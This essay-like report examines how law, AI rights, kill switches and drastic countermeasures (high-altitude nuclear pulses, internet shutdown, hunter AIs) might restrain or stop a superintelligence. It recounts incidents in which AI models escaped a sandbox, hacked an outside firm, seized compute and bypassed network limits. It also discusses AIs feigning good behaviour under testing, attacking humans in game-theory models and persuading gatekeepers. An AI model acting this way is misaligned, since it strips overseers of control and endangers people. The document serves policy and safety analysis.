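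All of this assumes that the target country cannot retaliate with much force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that eliminating a rival's programme is probably not feasible when the rival is the United States or China, the two leading countries in AI, because both have nuclear weapons. Each also has many data centres, and China has its own chip industry, so a strike on either country would carry the most danger and delay its AI programme the least.

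An attack also has to come early, because destroying a data centre doesn't remove a finished model once someone has taken a copy elsewhere. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, but anyone with a copy can run it on one or two servers.

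## Whether a superintelligence can itself be bound by law

If somebody builds a superintelligence anyway, the law against building one has failed, but other laws remain. Nearly every country forbids killing, theft and breaking into computers. A machine that obeyed those laws would be much less dangerous, whatever its goals. Whether it would obey them depends on which human reasons for obeying the law it could share.

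### Why people obey

Legal philosophers distinguish two attitudes to the law, and *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to machines. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him, and so breaks the law whenever he expects to gain more than he would lose. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart described people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and may follow it even when nobody is watching.

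Most people seem to have some of each attitude. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that belief in the authorities' legitimacy predicted obedience better than fear of punishment did. People also obey because the law is useful to them. For example, a shopkeeper can sell to a stranger on credit because a court will make the stranger pay.

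An AI could in principle have any of these reasons. Punishment could deter it if it valued something that people could take away. Trade could attract it if it wanted something that people could supply. If it simply accepted the rules, it might follow them however strong it became, but somebody would have to make it accept them.

### Putting a machine in court

An AI currently has no legal duties or rights. It is the property of the company that made it, which may change or delete it at will. In 2014 a New York court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a legal person, partly because a chimpanzee cannot bear legal duties. The law treats software in much the same way.

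Corporations are a more promising precedent, since they aren't human but can own property, sue and pay fines. But a corporation acts only through people, whom a court can send to prison. If a superintelligence ran its own affairs, there might be no such people to imprison. A fine couldn't punish it if it owned nothing, and confining one copy would achieve little if others were still running.

The remaining penalty is to switch the machine off. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that this is a poor deterrent, because a company already has strong reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's. An AI that expects to be switched off or retrained even if it behaves well loses nothing more by behaving badly.

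A court also needs jurisdiction. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warns that a harmful AI system may not stay within one country and may be impossible to link to any particular country. Each copy runs on a chip somewhere, and a local court could order the chip's owner to turn the chip off. But if copies were running in thirty countries, thirty governments might have to act at almost the same time, because the system could move its work to whichever country was slowest to act.

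Chesterman proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to help states enforce common prohibitions, including a ban on uncontainable AI. The agency could decide which government should act. But its rules would bind states and companies rather than the AI itself, and they would work only if somebody could stop the machine. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) similarly makes a superintelligence's respect for law depend largely on people's ability to punish it or shut it down.

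### Common laws without common values

The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argued that it matters more for people and machines to share a law than to share values. He suggested that most people who had to emigrate would look for a country where they could prosper and the law protected them from predators, rather than study surveys of its people's values. People with very different religions and ambitions already live together under shared laws.

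Rules are also easier to check than values. A regulator can find out whether a bank holds enough capital, but not whether its directors care about its depositors. This matters more for a mind that people cannot predict, because a clever machine could defend almost any action as a step towards a good end. Even if its programmers were sure of its values, everyone else would have to trust the programmers.

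One objection to relying on law is that a superintelligence might overpower or outwit anyone who tried to enforce it, whereas banks obey regulators because governments are stronger than banks. A superintelligence could find loopholes, hide evidence, win over officials or get the law changed, as companies already do with ordinary human intelligence.

Hanson's argument holds up better if there are many AIs and none is stronger than the rest combined. They would then need law to keep the peace among themselves, and might hesitate to weaken it by robbing people. Hanson has compared people in such a world to today's pensioners, who no longer work but whose savings are generally safe, partly because the same laws protect everyone else's savings.

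History only partly supports this comparison. In the nineteenth century, American courts enforced contracts between settlers while the government took land from Native Americans. A society can have dependable property law for its members and none for outsiders, and AIs could likewise have property law that protects only AIs. Salib and Goldstein also think that the first human-level AI might act as a single agent even if it ran as millions of copies, because the copies would share the same goals. In that case, it would not need a law among equals.

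Hanson's case is therefore reasonable if AIs improve gradually and hold one another in check, but law would offer little protection against one system that could defeat everyone else.

### Why Salib and Goldstein expect war

Salib and Goldstein try to show that a selfish AI could have good reasons to keep the peace. They accept that banning such AIs might be wise if it were feasible, and ask what the law could do if someone builds them anyway.

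The argument begins with a game between people and an AI that has its own goals, plans ahead and is roughly as capable as people. Each side can attack or leave the other alone. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, while an attack by the AI means permanently taking power from people. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
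|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

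Salib and Goldstein consider giving the AI a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. People could still make it work for them, but would have to treat it better. In their example, an AI with this right gets 1,500 if it obeys, and people get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 from war, so it does better by obeying. This peace is fragile, because if a successful attack had been worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only that much to divide. The AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer using it to leaving it alone, so no division would satisfy both.

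The AI would also doubt that the right would last. Every improvement in its treatment requires people to give something up, so they would be tempted to withdraw the right later. If they expected the AI to become stronger than them, they might prefer to attack while they could still win.

### Contracts that make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who wrongfully harmed them. Corporations already have these rights. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals, and a court would enforce the bargain. Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the case. But courts could enforce thousands of small bargains that each left both sides better off.

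In their model, each bargain gives each side 3 units. After 1,667 bargains each side has 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have taken by a successful surprise attack. Peace then yields more than war, and the difference grows the longer peace lasts.

The calculation leaves out impatience and the risk that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more bargains are needed, but that is true only if the discounting is mild. Suppose trade has a chance r of ending after each bargain. The expected total is then 3 ÷ r, however long the two sides hope to continue, and it exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%. With one bargain a week, that allows about a 3% chance each year that trade will end. An AI that expected a better model to take over its customers within a year would face a risk above that limit. The limit would be higher if the gains from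 trade grew over time, as Salib and Goldstein expect.

Trust is a further difficulty. Once trade is worth more than 5,000, each side does best to cooperate if the other cooperates, but still does best to attack if the other attacks. Let V be the value of continued trade and p the chance that the other side will keep the peace. Cooperating is worth pV, and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Cooperation is the better choice when

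p > 1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000)

| Value of continued trade | Confidence needed that the other side will keep the peace |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

Trade would therefore rarely keep the peace if it were only slightly better than conquest, but very valuable trade could do so even between parties that deeply distrust each other. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, to AIs still too weak to be a threat. By doing so, people would give up something they could have taken by force, which would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

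Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914, and in all these cases both sides were human, so neither could do without human workers.

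### What a stronger AI would still want from people

The argument works only if people have something to sell. An AI might pay for land or computers, but only until it owned them. After that, peace would depend on whether it still had reason to pay for human labour.

Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring somebody who is worse than you at a job. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work. She is better off paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI with too few chips might hire people to maintain its servers, even though it could direct robots to do the job better, because directing the robots would tie up chips worth more to it than the wages.

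This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy were the scarce resource, the AI would do better to take the power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would escape this shortage, for example by inventing fusion reactors.

Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade compared with having no trade, but not that the stronger side gains more by trading than by taking everything. It also doesn't guarantee a living wage. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, because keeping a horse came to cost more than its work was worth. Salib and Goldstein want people and AIs to give each other rights that horses lacked, such as the rights to own property and to sue, but these would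 protect people little if people could no longer enforce them.

War therefore has to remain costly for the AI too. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both would accept any peaceful division that gave them more than that. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1%, it would expect about 98% from fighting. People could then hope to keep at most about 2% of present resources in a peace agreement. That might be enough to live on if trade made the world much richer, but the AI would set the terms.

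Salib and Goldstein argue that AI rights matter most for systems that could win a war against humanity but might lose it. Rights matter little for weak systems, which people can control without them. If the first AIs considered for rights could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, Salib and Goldstein write, humans would die whether or not they granted those rights.

### When rights make things worse

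An AI with property can buy computing power, weapons and political influence. A system that kept the peace at first could use its earnings to become strong enough to attack safely. People would then face a much more dangerous enemy than if they had fought it earlier.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, or invest in weapons or political influence. It would have to keep records of how it used its computing power and let officials monitor it. It would have no right to privacy, to copy itself freely or to improve itself. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI become uncontrollable, since the violation might cause no immediate harm. Fines and trading bans could deter an AI only if it had money and contracts to lose.

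They conclude that rights, if they affect the danger at all, are more likely to reduce it than to increase it. This follows largely from their assumption that a capable AI with different goals will almost certainly attack if it has no rights. If the AI would have stayed under control or wanted little, giving it money and independence would only add to the danger. The duties also require officials to notice when an AI is secretly becoming more capable, which would be at least as hard as finding a forbidden training run.

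### Building obedience in

O'Keefe and colleagues want AIs to obey the law without weighing the consequences of breaking it. They call an AI that obeys only to keep its owner out of trouble a "henchman", the machine equivalent of Holmes's bad man. They want the law to require AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes work such as government. The agents would have legal duties, though not necessarily rights, and would serve their owners loyally within the law.

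O'Keefe and colleagues worry mainly about people abusing power. A president who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse because they object or fear prison. AI henchmen would neither object nor fear prison. This is a good reason to require even AI systems far weaker than a superintelligence to follow the law, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that their case does not depend on fears of extinction.

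Like Hanson, they prefer law to values, but mainly because law is more legitimate. Legislatures and courts make the law in public, while a company chooses its model's values largely by itself. When Google's Gemini image generator drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse in 2024, critics accused the company of imposing its politics on users. Modern AI can also read statutes and court decisions directly, so programmers would not have to translate the law into code.

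But an AI that understands a law may not be disposed to obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI reliably follow any set of constraints. A developer who wanted a law-abiding AI might therefore fail to build one. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers the proposal legally workable, since legal systems already recognise some bodies that lack full personhood. Its technical feasibility is more doubtful, because a system could obey the law while its developers were testing it and stop when they were no longer watching.

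A superintelligence that truly accepted the law would not need policing, but getting it to accept the law is the same technical problem that led people to look to law. It may be harder than other versions of that problem. A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post introducing the idea, pointed out that "let people switch you off" could be a law. Anyone who could make a machine obey every law could therefore make it obey that one, which would already remove much of the danger.

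Existing law also has many gaps. Legislators wrote it for people and present technology, and a reader asked in another comment on the post how well Roman law would work today. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that many immoral acts are legal. A superintelligence might lawfully buy most of the world's farmland and power stations, and no legislature has had a reason to forbid any one buyer from doing this. Lawmakers could fill such gaps only if they noticed them in time and the superintelligence did not influence the vote.

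Research on law-following AI is at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) summarise the participants' ideas in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, without claiming that the participants agreed.

### A universal peace treaty

In *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty to Constrain the Risk of War from a Militarised Artificial Superintelligence* (2022), Elias Carayannis and John Draper consider the dangers that a state might use a superintelligence to conquer the world, or that the superintelligence might wage war on its own behalf. They propose an international treaty under which every state would end its existing wars and renounce new ones. They expect the treaty to influence states, and possibly a superintelligence too, because both might find it useful to conform.

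The treaty could help with states, because a government at peace with its neighbours has less reason to rush a military AI into use and would find it harder to justify giving one control of weapons. A system trained for war might also be more dangerous than one trained for medicine.

The weakest part of the argument is its extension from states to a superintelligence. States benefit from keeping treaties because they need trade and allies, and because other states can retaliate if they don't. A superintelligence might need none of these things and fear no retaliation. Like a non-party state, it would also never have agreed to the treaty. It might comply if its makers had trained it to value peace, but then its training, rather than the treaty, would be the reason it complied.

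### How strong a machine the law could hold

These arguments apply to AIs of different strengths. The middle column below describes a system that could defeat humanity but would run a serious risk of losing. The last column describes one that could win with almost no loss to itself.

| Reason to obey | People can reliably control it | It might win a war | It would win easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Works, but switching it off is simpler | Works only if it has something to lose | Fails |
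| Contracts and trade | Make little difference | Could keep the peace if trade is valuable and lasting | Fail |
| Law shared among many AIs | Human courts are enough | Plausible if AIs hold one another in check | Fails if one system can defeat the rest |
| Built-in obedience | Engineers can test and correct it | Works if training succeeded, but mistakes are costly | Works only if training succeeded, and nobody can correct it |
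| Peace treaty | Restrains the states that own it | May add slightly to the benefits of peace | Fails unless training made it peaceful |

A superintelligence does not automatically belong in the last column. One that depended on factories and power stations run by people might have good reasons to bargain for years, however clever it was. But it would also have a reason to end that dependence, and could do so lawfully by building its own robots and power stations. Salib and Goldstein's ban on unsupervised self-improvement would not prevent this, since the machine could become independent without becoming more intelligent. A law meant to keep it in the middle column would also have to limit how much of the economy it could own or run without people.

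## Using force against a superintelligence already running

If a superintelligence neither accepts the law nor fears it, people would have to stop it by force or withstand its attacks. How hard that is depends largely on where the machine runs. Its owner can switch it off if every copy is in a data centre the owner controls. But if copies are running on computers all over the world, nobody can switch them all off, and governments would have to consider measures that hurt everyone.

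### Switching off a system in a known place

OpenAI has already had to do this with much weaker systems. In July 2026 it was testing models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a sealed environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the sandbox to hold them.

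Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the break-in to 11–13 July and says OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the models had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests.

On 20 September a research model in training got past its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. It asked the chatbot 18 times for help with its task, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports. A monitoring system raised an alert and a reviewer acknowledged it. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later (NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*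 quotes the company's explanation). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains them without live internet access.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new system for stopping research jobs. Each job has an identification number, which the software running the model checks with a central service before producing any output. If someone has stopped the job, the service refuses permission. The model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after the job is stopped, because the software briefly stores permissions instead of checking each time. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that if the central service fails, the software refuses all requests.

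OpenAI put the switch in the layer that runs the models, so it does not rely on a job to obey a shutdown order. It chose that layer because researchers constantly rewrite the code for individual jobs. Since no model can think without computing time, this kind of switch could work even on a superintelligence, provided that the superintelligence still depended on those chips and had not tampered with the software.

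But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system orders the stop. In July, OpenAI took about six days after the break-in to notice suspicious activity. In September, most of the delay came between noticing and acting. A faster switch would not have shortened the first delay, and would have shortened the second only if somebody had given the order promptly.

Both steps would be harder with a superintelligence. OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A hostile system might also behave well until it was too powerful to stop, as Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010. The switch might then work, but nobody would see a reason to use it. The September incident is weak evidence about such a system, because the model was looking for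 help with a search and stopped when staff shut it down.

Control Room also covers only research, and OpenAI has separate ways to withdraw the models its customers use. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that even inside the company, a model gains much wider access once staff start working with it, including to the internet, internal messages and code. If hospitals, banks and power companies came to depend on a superintelligence, switching it off could kill people. Whoever had the authority to do so would need strong evidence before acting, and might wait too long to get it.

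Governments have not settled who should have the authority to order an emergency stop. Hall writes in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that experts are considering both what a stop would involve and who would decide to use it. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The title refers to superintelligences built in the United States, and a British switch would not reach them unless they ran on computers in Britain.

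Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, doubt that alignment and reliable off switches would be enough. They argue that even a fully aligned system, one that behaves as people intend, could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They propose shared limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies could raise these limits as safety methods improved. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

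### Last resorts against a system that has spread

Discussions of rogue AI, meaning a system that acts outside human control and against its developers' intentions, often end with someone suggesting a drastic way to stop it. Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND, told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without thinking them through. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three such options.

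He considers only the most extreme case, in which the AI has spread around the world or is about to, it can keep running without human maintenance, and people have established that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He chooses measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice.

**Nuclear explosions in space.** One idea is to destroy the electronics that a rogue AI runs on by exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates damaging voltages in wires on the ground. In 1962 an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away.

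The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire and could ruin the small components connected to it. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field tenfold, and concrete also gives some protection. Vermeer thinks large computing centres may be especially well shielded. The pulse might therefore spare many of the AI's computers while wrecking the electricity grid, which people also depend on. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

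One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field is above three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. For a tenth of the Earth's land, the calculation is:

(150 million km² × 10%) ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 detonations

Covering all the land on Earth would take about 1,500 explosions on the same assumptions. Each explosion also disturbs the atmosphere that helps create the pulse, so the attackers would have to wait an unknown time before the next one.

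The greatest danger is retaliation. Other nuclear powers would see American warheads exploding above them and their infrastructure failing, which would look like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks even friendly countries might strike back. The United States could explain its purpose beforehand, but other governments would have to believe it, and the option would lose its main advantage, that one country can use it alone.

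The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people. If the AI recovered from backups or still had working robots, people would have to fight it without the power and communications they had destroyed. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions would hold, especially for a worldwide attack.

**Shutting down the internet.** Cutting connections might stop a rogue AI from spreading further or coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

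- making the large networks that form the internet's backbone stop passing on traffic
- shutting down the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses
- physically disconnecting cables and the exchanges where networks meet

Shutting down the backbone would require control of nearly all the companies that run it at once, and most are probably outside the United States. Shutting down the directory looks easier, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many networks keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would continue for about a day. A capable AI also might not need the directory, which exists mainly because people find names easier to use than numbers.

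Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough, but it has more than 1,000 exchanges and around 600 existing or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. A few exchanges carry a disproportionate share of the traffic, so disabling them would cause severe disruption. Vermeer still doubts that this would stop an AI, because traffic could take other routes. Disconnecting everything would require sending thousands of people to hundreds of sites and getting nearly every country to agree.

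Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every affected computer and organise that work without the internet. Meanwhile, payments, emergency services, traffic control and military communications could fail. A short shutdown might still be worthwhile if engineers already knew how to remove the AI and needed only to keep it from coming back while they worked.

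**Sending AI against AI.** Vermeer's third option uses narrow AI tools with little or no ability to pursue goals of their own. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would multiply across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another would search for the rogue AI and delete it. These tools could be much more selective than a nuclear pulse, but they remain speculative. Their makers might lose control of them too, and those that spread by themselves could damage the computers they were meant to rescue.

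It is also unclear whether narrow tools could beat a superintelligence. *option control* examines the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. If so, defenders would need a second superintelligence they could trust, and anyone able to build one would already have solved most of the technical problem that led people to consider force. If not, many weaker systems might be enough. OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

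### What Vermeer left out

Vermeer excluded local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or dividing a network into separate parts. He also excluded nontechnical measures, such as attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, which would include the bargains that Salib and Goldstein propose. He thinks both kinds are probably essential to any overall strategy. He briefly considered microwave weapons and missile strikes on computing and power sites, but dropped them because they would be hard to use on a global scale.

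These omissions matter because an AI that needed thousands of advanced chips could run in relatively few places, and electricity companies could disconnect many of them without a nuclear explosion. Vermeer himself says that if authorities could identify specific targets, cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be a better option. His study gives good reason to doubt three drastic measures, but it does not show that a rogue AI would be unstoppable.

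Local measures work only if someone knows where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten thought investigators might be unable to trace around a million leading AI chips. A treaty that gathered chips into declared sites would leave a rogue AI fewer places to run and give governments a list of buildings to disconnect. The MIRI draft agreement could therefore be useful even if it failed to prevent a superintelligence. It would help less if the system could run on the clusters of 16 chips or fewer that the draft leaves unsupervised.

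### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Governments would also have to make these decisions with poor information. RAND has tried to learn what that might be like by asking people to play senior American officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, each with different players.

Each exercise lasts two hours. RAND chooses ten to sixteen participants for their careers and knowledge, and they need no preparation. They play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of senior officials who advise the president, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The participants discuss possible responses prepared by their fictional staffs and agree on what to recommend.

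In the first turn, the United States is suffering a massive cyberattack and cannot tell who is responsible. The second turn is set about a week later. Investigators have found that uncontrolled AI agents caused the attack and are spreading through the world's computers. The agents control some robots, drones, and water and power systems, and nobody knows what they want. The players must advise the president again.

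The players advised very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and Smith and colleagues call these responses "mutually incompatible". The players therefore wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many also thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far.

That last judgement depends a lot on the scenario, in which the AI was already widely distributed when the players learned what it was. Four short games are also weak evidence of how often real officials would make a particular choice. They are better evidence that officials would lack information and plans they badly needed, since different groups had the same problem. Vermeer helped to write the exercise report, so its pessimistic conclusions are not fully independent of his own study.

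The players asked for three things to be ready before a crisis: experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, infrastructure with secure communications and backups, and a detailed response plan. Most of the experts work for private companies. The government would also need the owners of affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing, and it might not have the legal or technical means to look for itself. The response plan would need to cover how to find and shut down compromised machines, including robots, and the players thought the United States had not done the work to produce one.

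### Attribution, speed and other countries

Blaming the wrong attacker could lead a government to respond in a way that makes things worse. If China had launched the attack, American officials might retaliate against Chinese networks or threaten something worse. If a rogue AI had launched it, they would need China to remove the AI from Chinese computers and share what it knew, and a mistaken retaliation would make that cooperation much less likely. Blaming a rogue AI for a Chinese attack would also be dangerous, because American officials might reveal weaknesses in their own defences to China, thinking it was a fellow victim.

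States would also have reason to lie. A government could attack a rival and then claim that one of its own AI systems had got loose. It might also hide a real loss of control out of fear or embarrassment. Other countries would want proof before they shut down their own networks, but collecting it would take time.

To illustrate how the delay might matter, suppose a rogue AI is running on 100 computers and the number doubles every day. These figures are invented, and real growth would slow as the AI ran out of suitable machines.

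| Delay before anyone acts | Computers running the AI |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 100 |
| 2.5 hours | 107 |
| 1 week | 12,800 |
| 2 weeks | 1.6 million |

At this rate, a delay of two and a half hours, like OpenAI's in September, makes little difference. After a week, the gap between the two turns of the exercise, stopping the AI would take many governments instead of one company. If the number of computers running the AI doubled every hour, even a delay of two and a half hours would matter, because the AI would by then be on more than 500 computers.

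Under the same model, defenders would need other countries to help. If they removed the AI from 90% of the computers and it then spread at the old rate, it would recover in log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 days. If they removed it from 99%, it would recover in about 6.6 days. A single country that hosted a tenth of the copies and refused to act could therefore undo everyone else's work within a week. The defenders would do much better if they could also protect the computers they had cleaned, but they would need to know how the AI got in.

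A coalition can punish a state that builds a forbidden data centre by bombing the site without the owner's permission. But to stop a superintelligence that has already spread, it needs owners everywhere to inspect and switch off their own machines, and bombing a reluctant country would probably make that harder. Vermeer similarly concludes from his three options that governments should coordinate before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice would take great risks and probably fail.

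### Hardening the targets in advance

Vermeer is more hopeful about defences that people build beforehand. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater reject the idea that a superintelligence would be almost all-powerful, because it would still have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Greater intelligence does not necessarily defeat a defence that rests on one of those limits.

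Encryption is a good example. A key made of 256 random binary digits has about 10^77 possible values. If a machine as fast as 100,000 H100s could test one value with every operation, or 10^20 values a second, it would still need around 4 × 10^49 years to try them all. But a long key protects only against guessing. An attacker might instead find a flaw in the cipher or the software, steal the key, or persuade someone to hand it over.

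*hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on RAND's work, rejects RAND's suggestion that many existing safeguards might keep out an AI of any intelligence. It objects that people have already got round many of the proposed safeguards. Stuxnet, for example, crossed an air gap in Iran, meaning it reached computers that were kept off any outside network. Encryption and cages that block radio signals are of little use if an attacker can manipulate the people who control them.

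The two sides are closer on persuasion. Yudkowsky used to play an AI that tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and he often but not always won. RAND's researchers propose requiring several people to agree before anyone can bypass an important control. If an AI had an independent 10% chance of persuading each of four people, it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of persuading all four.

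That looks safe for one site, but an attacker could try many. With 10,000 sites guarded this way, the chance that at least one would fail is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. Adding two more people at each site would cut it to about 1%. However, the guards' chances of failing would not really be independent. An argument that convinced one guard might convince the others, particularly if they had the same training or trusted the same false report. The commentary describes RAND's claim that a chain of guards could make an attack vanishingly unlikely to succeed as exciting if true, but uncertain.

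The amount of work is a bigger obstacle. The commentary imagines an AI that kills 1% of humanity, about 83 million people, and frightens the rest into submission. Preventing that would mean protecting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water supplies, nuclear power plants, and self-driving cars. RAND's approach also calls for repeated checks of every safeguard, which might take years. If an AI became superintelligent within weeks, most of the world would still be undefended. An AI that invented a new kind of weapon could also bypass defences designed against the old ones.

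The commentary nevertheless recommends trying to harden infrastructure. Unlike safety training, which protects people only from the AI that receives it, hardened infrastructure would help against any attacker, including a dictator with an obedient superintelligence, a company trying to seize power, or criminals using a model whose weights are public. It would also ease one problem in the Robot Insurgency exercise, since a water company can restore its pumps from a protected backup before anyone knows who attacked them.

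Some of this work overlaps with preparations for ordinary conflict, such as the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend. But a data centre hardened against a hostile state, with its own power supply and strong protection against sabotage, would also be harder for the authorities to disable if the AI inside it turned hostile. Its owner could reduce this danger by protecting the building against outsiders while keeping a simple way to cut the power by hand.
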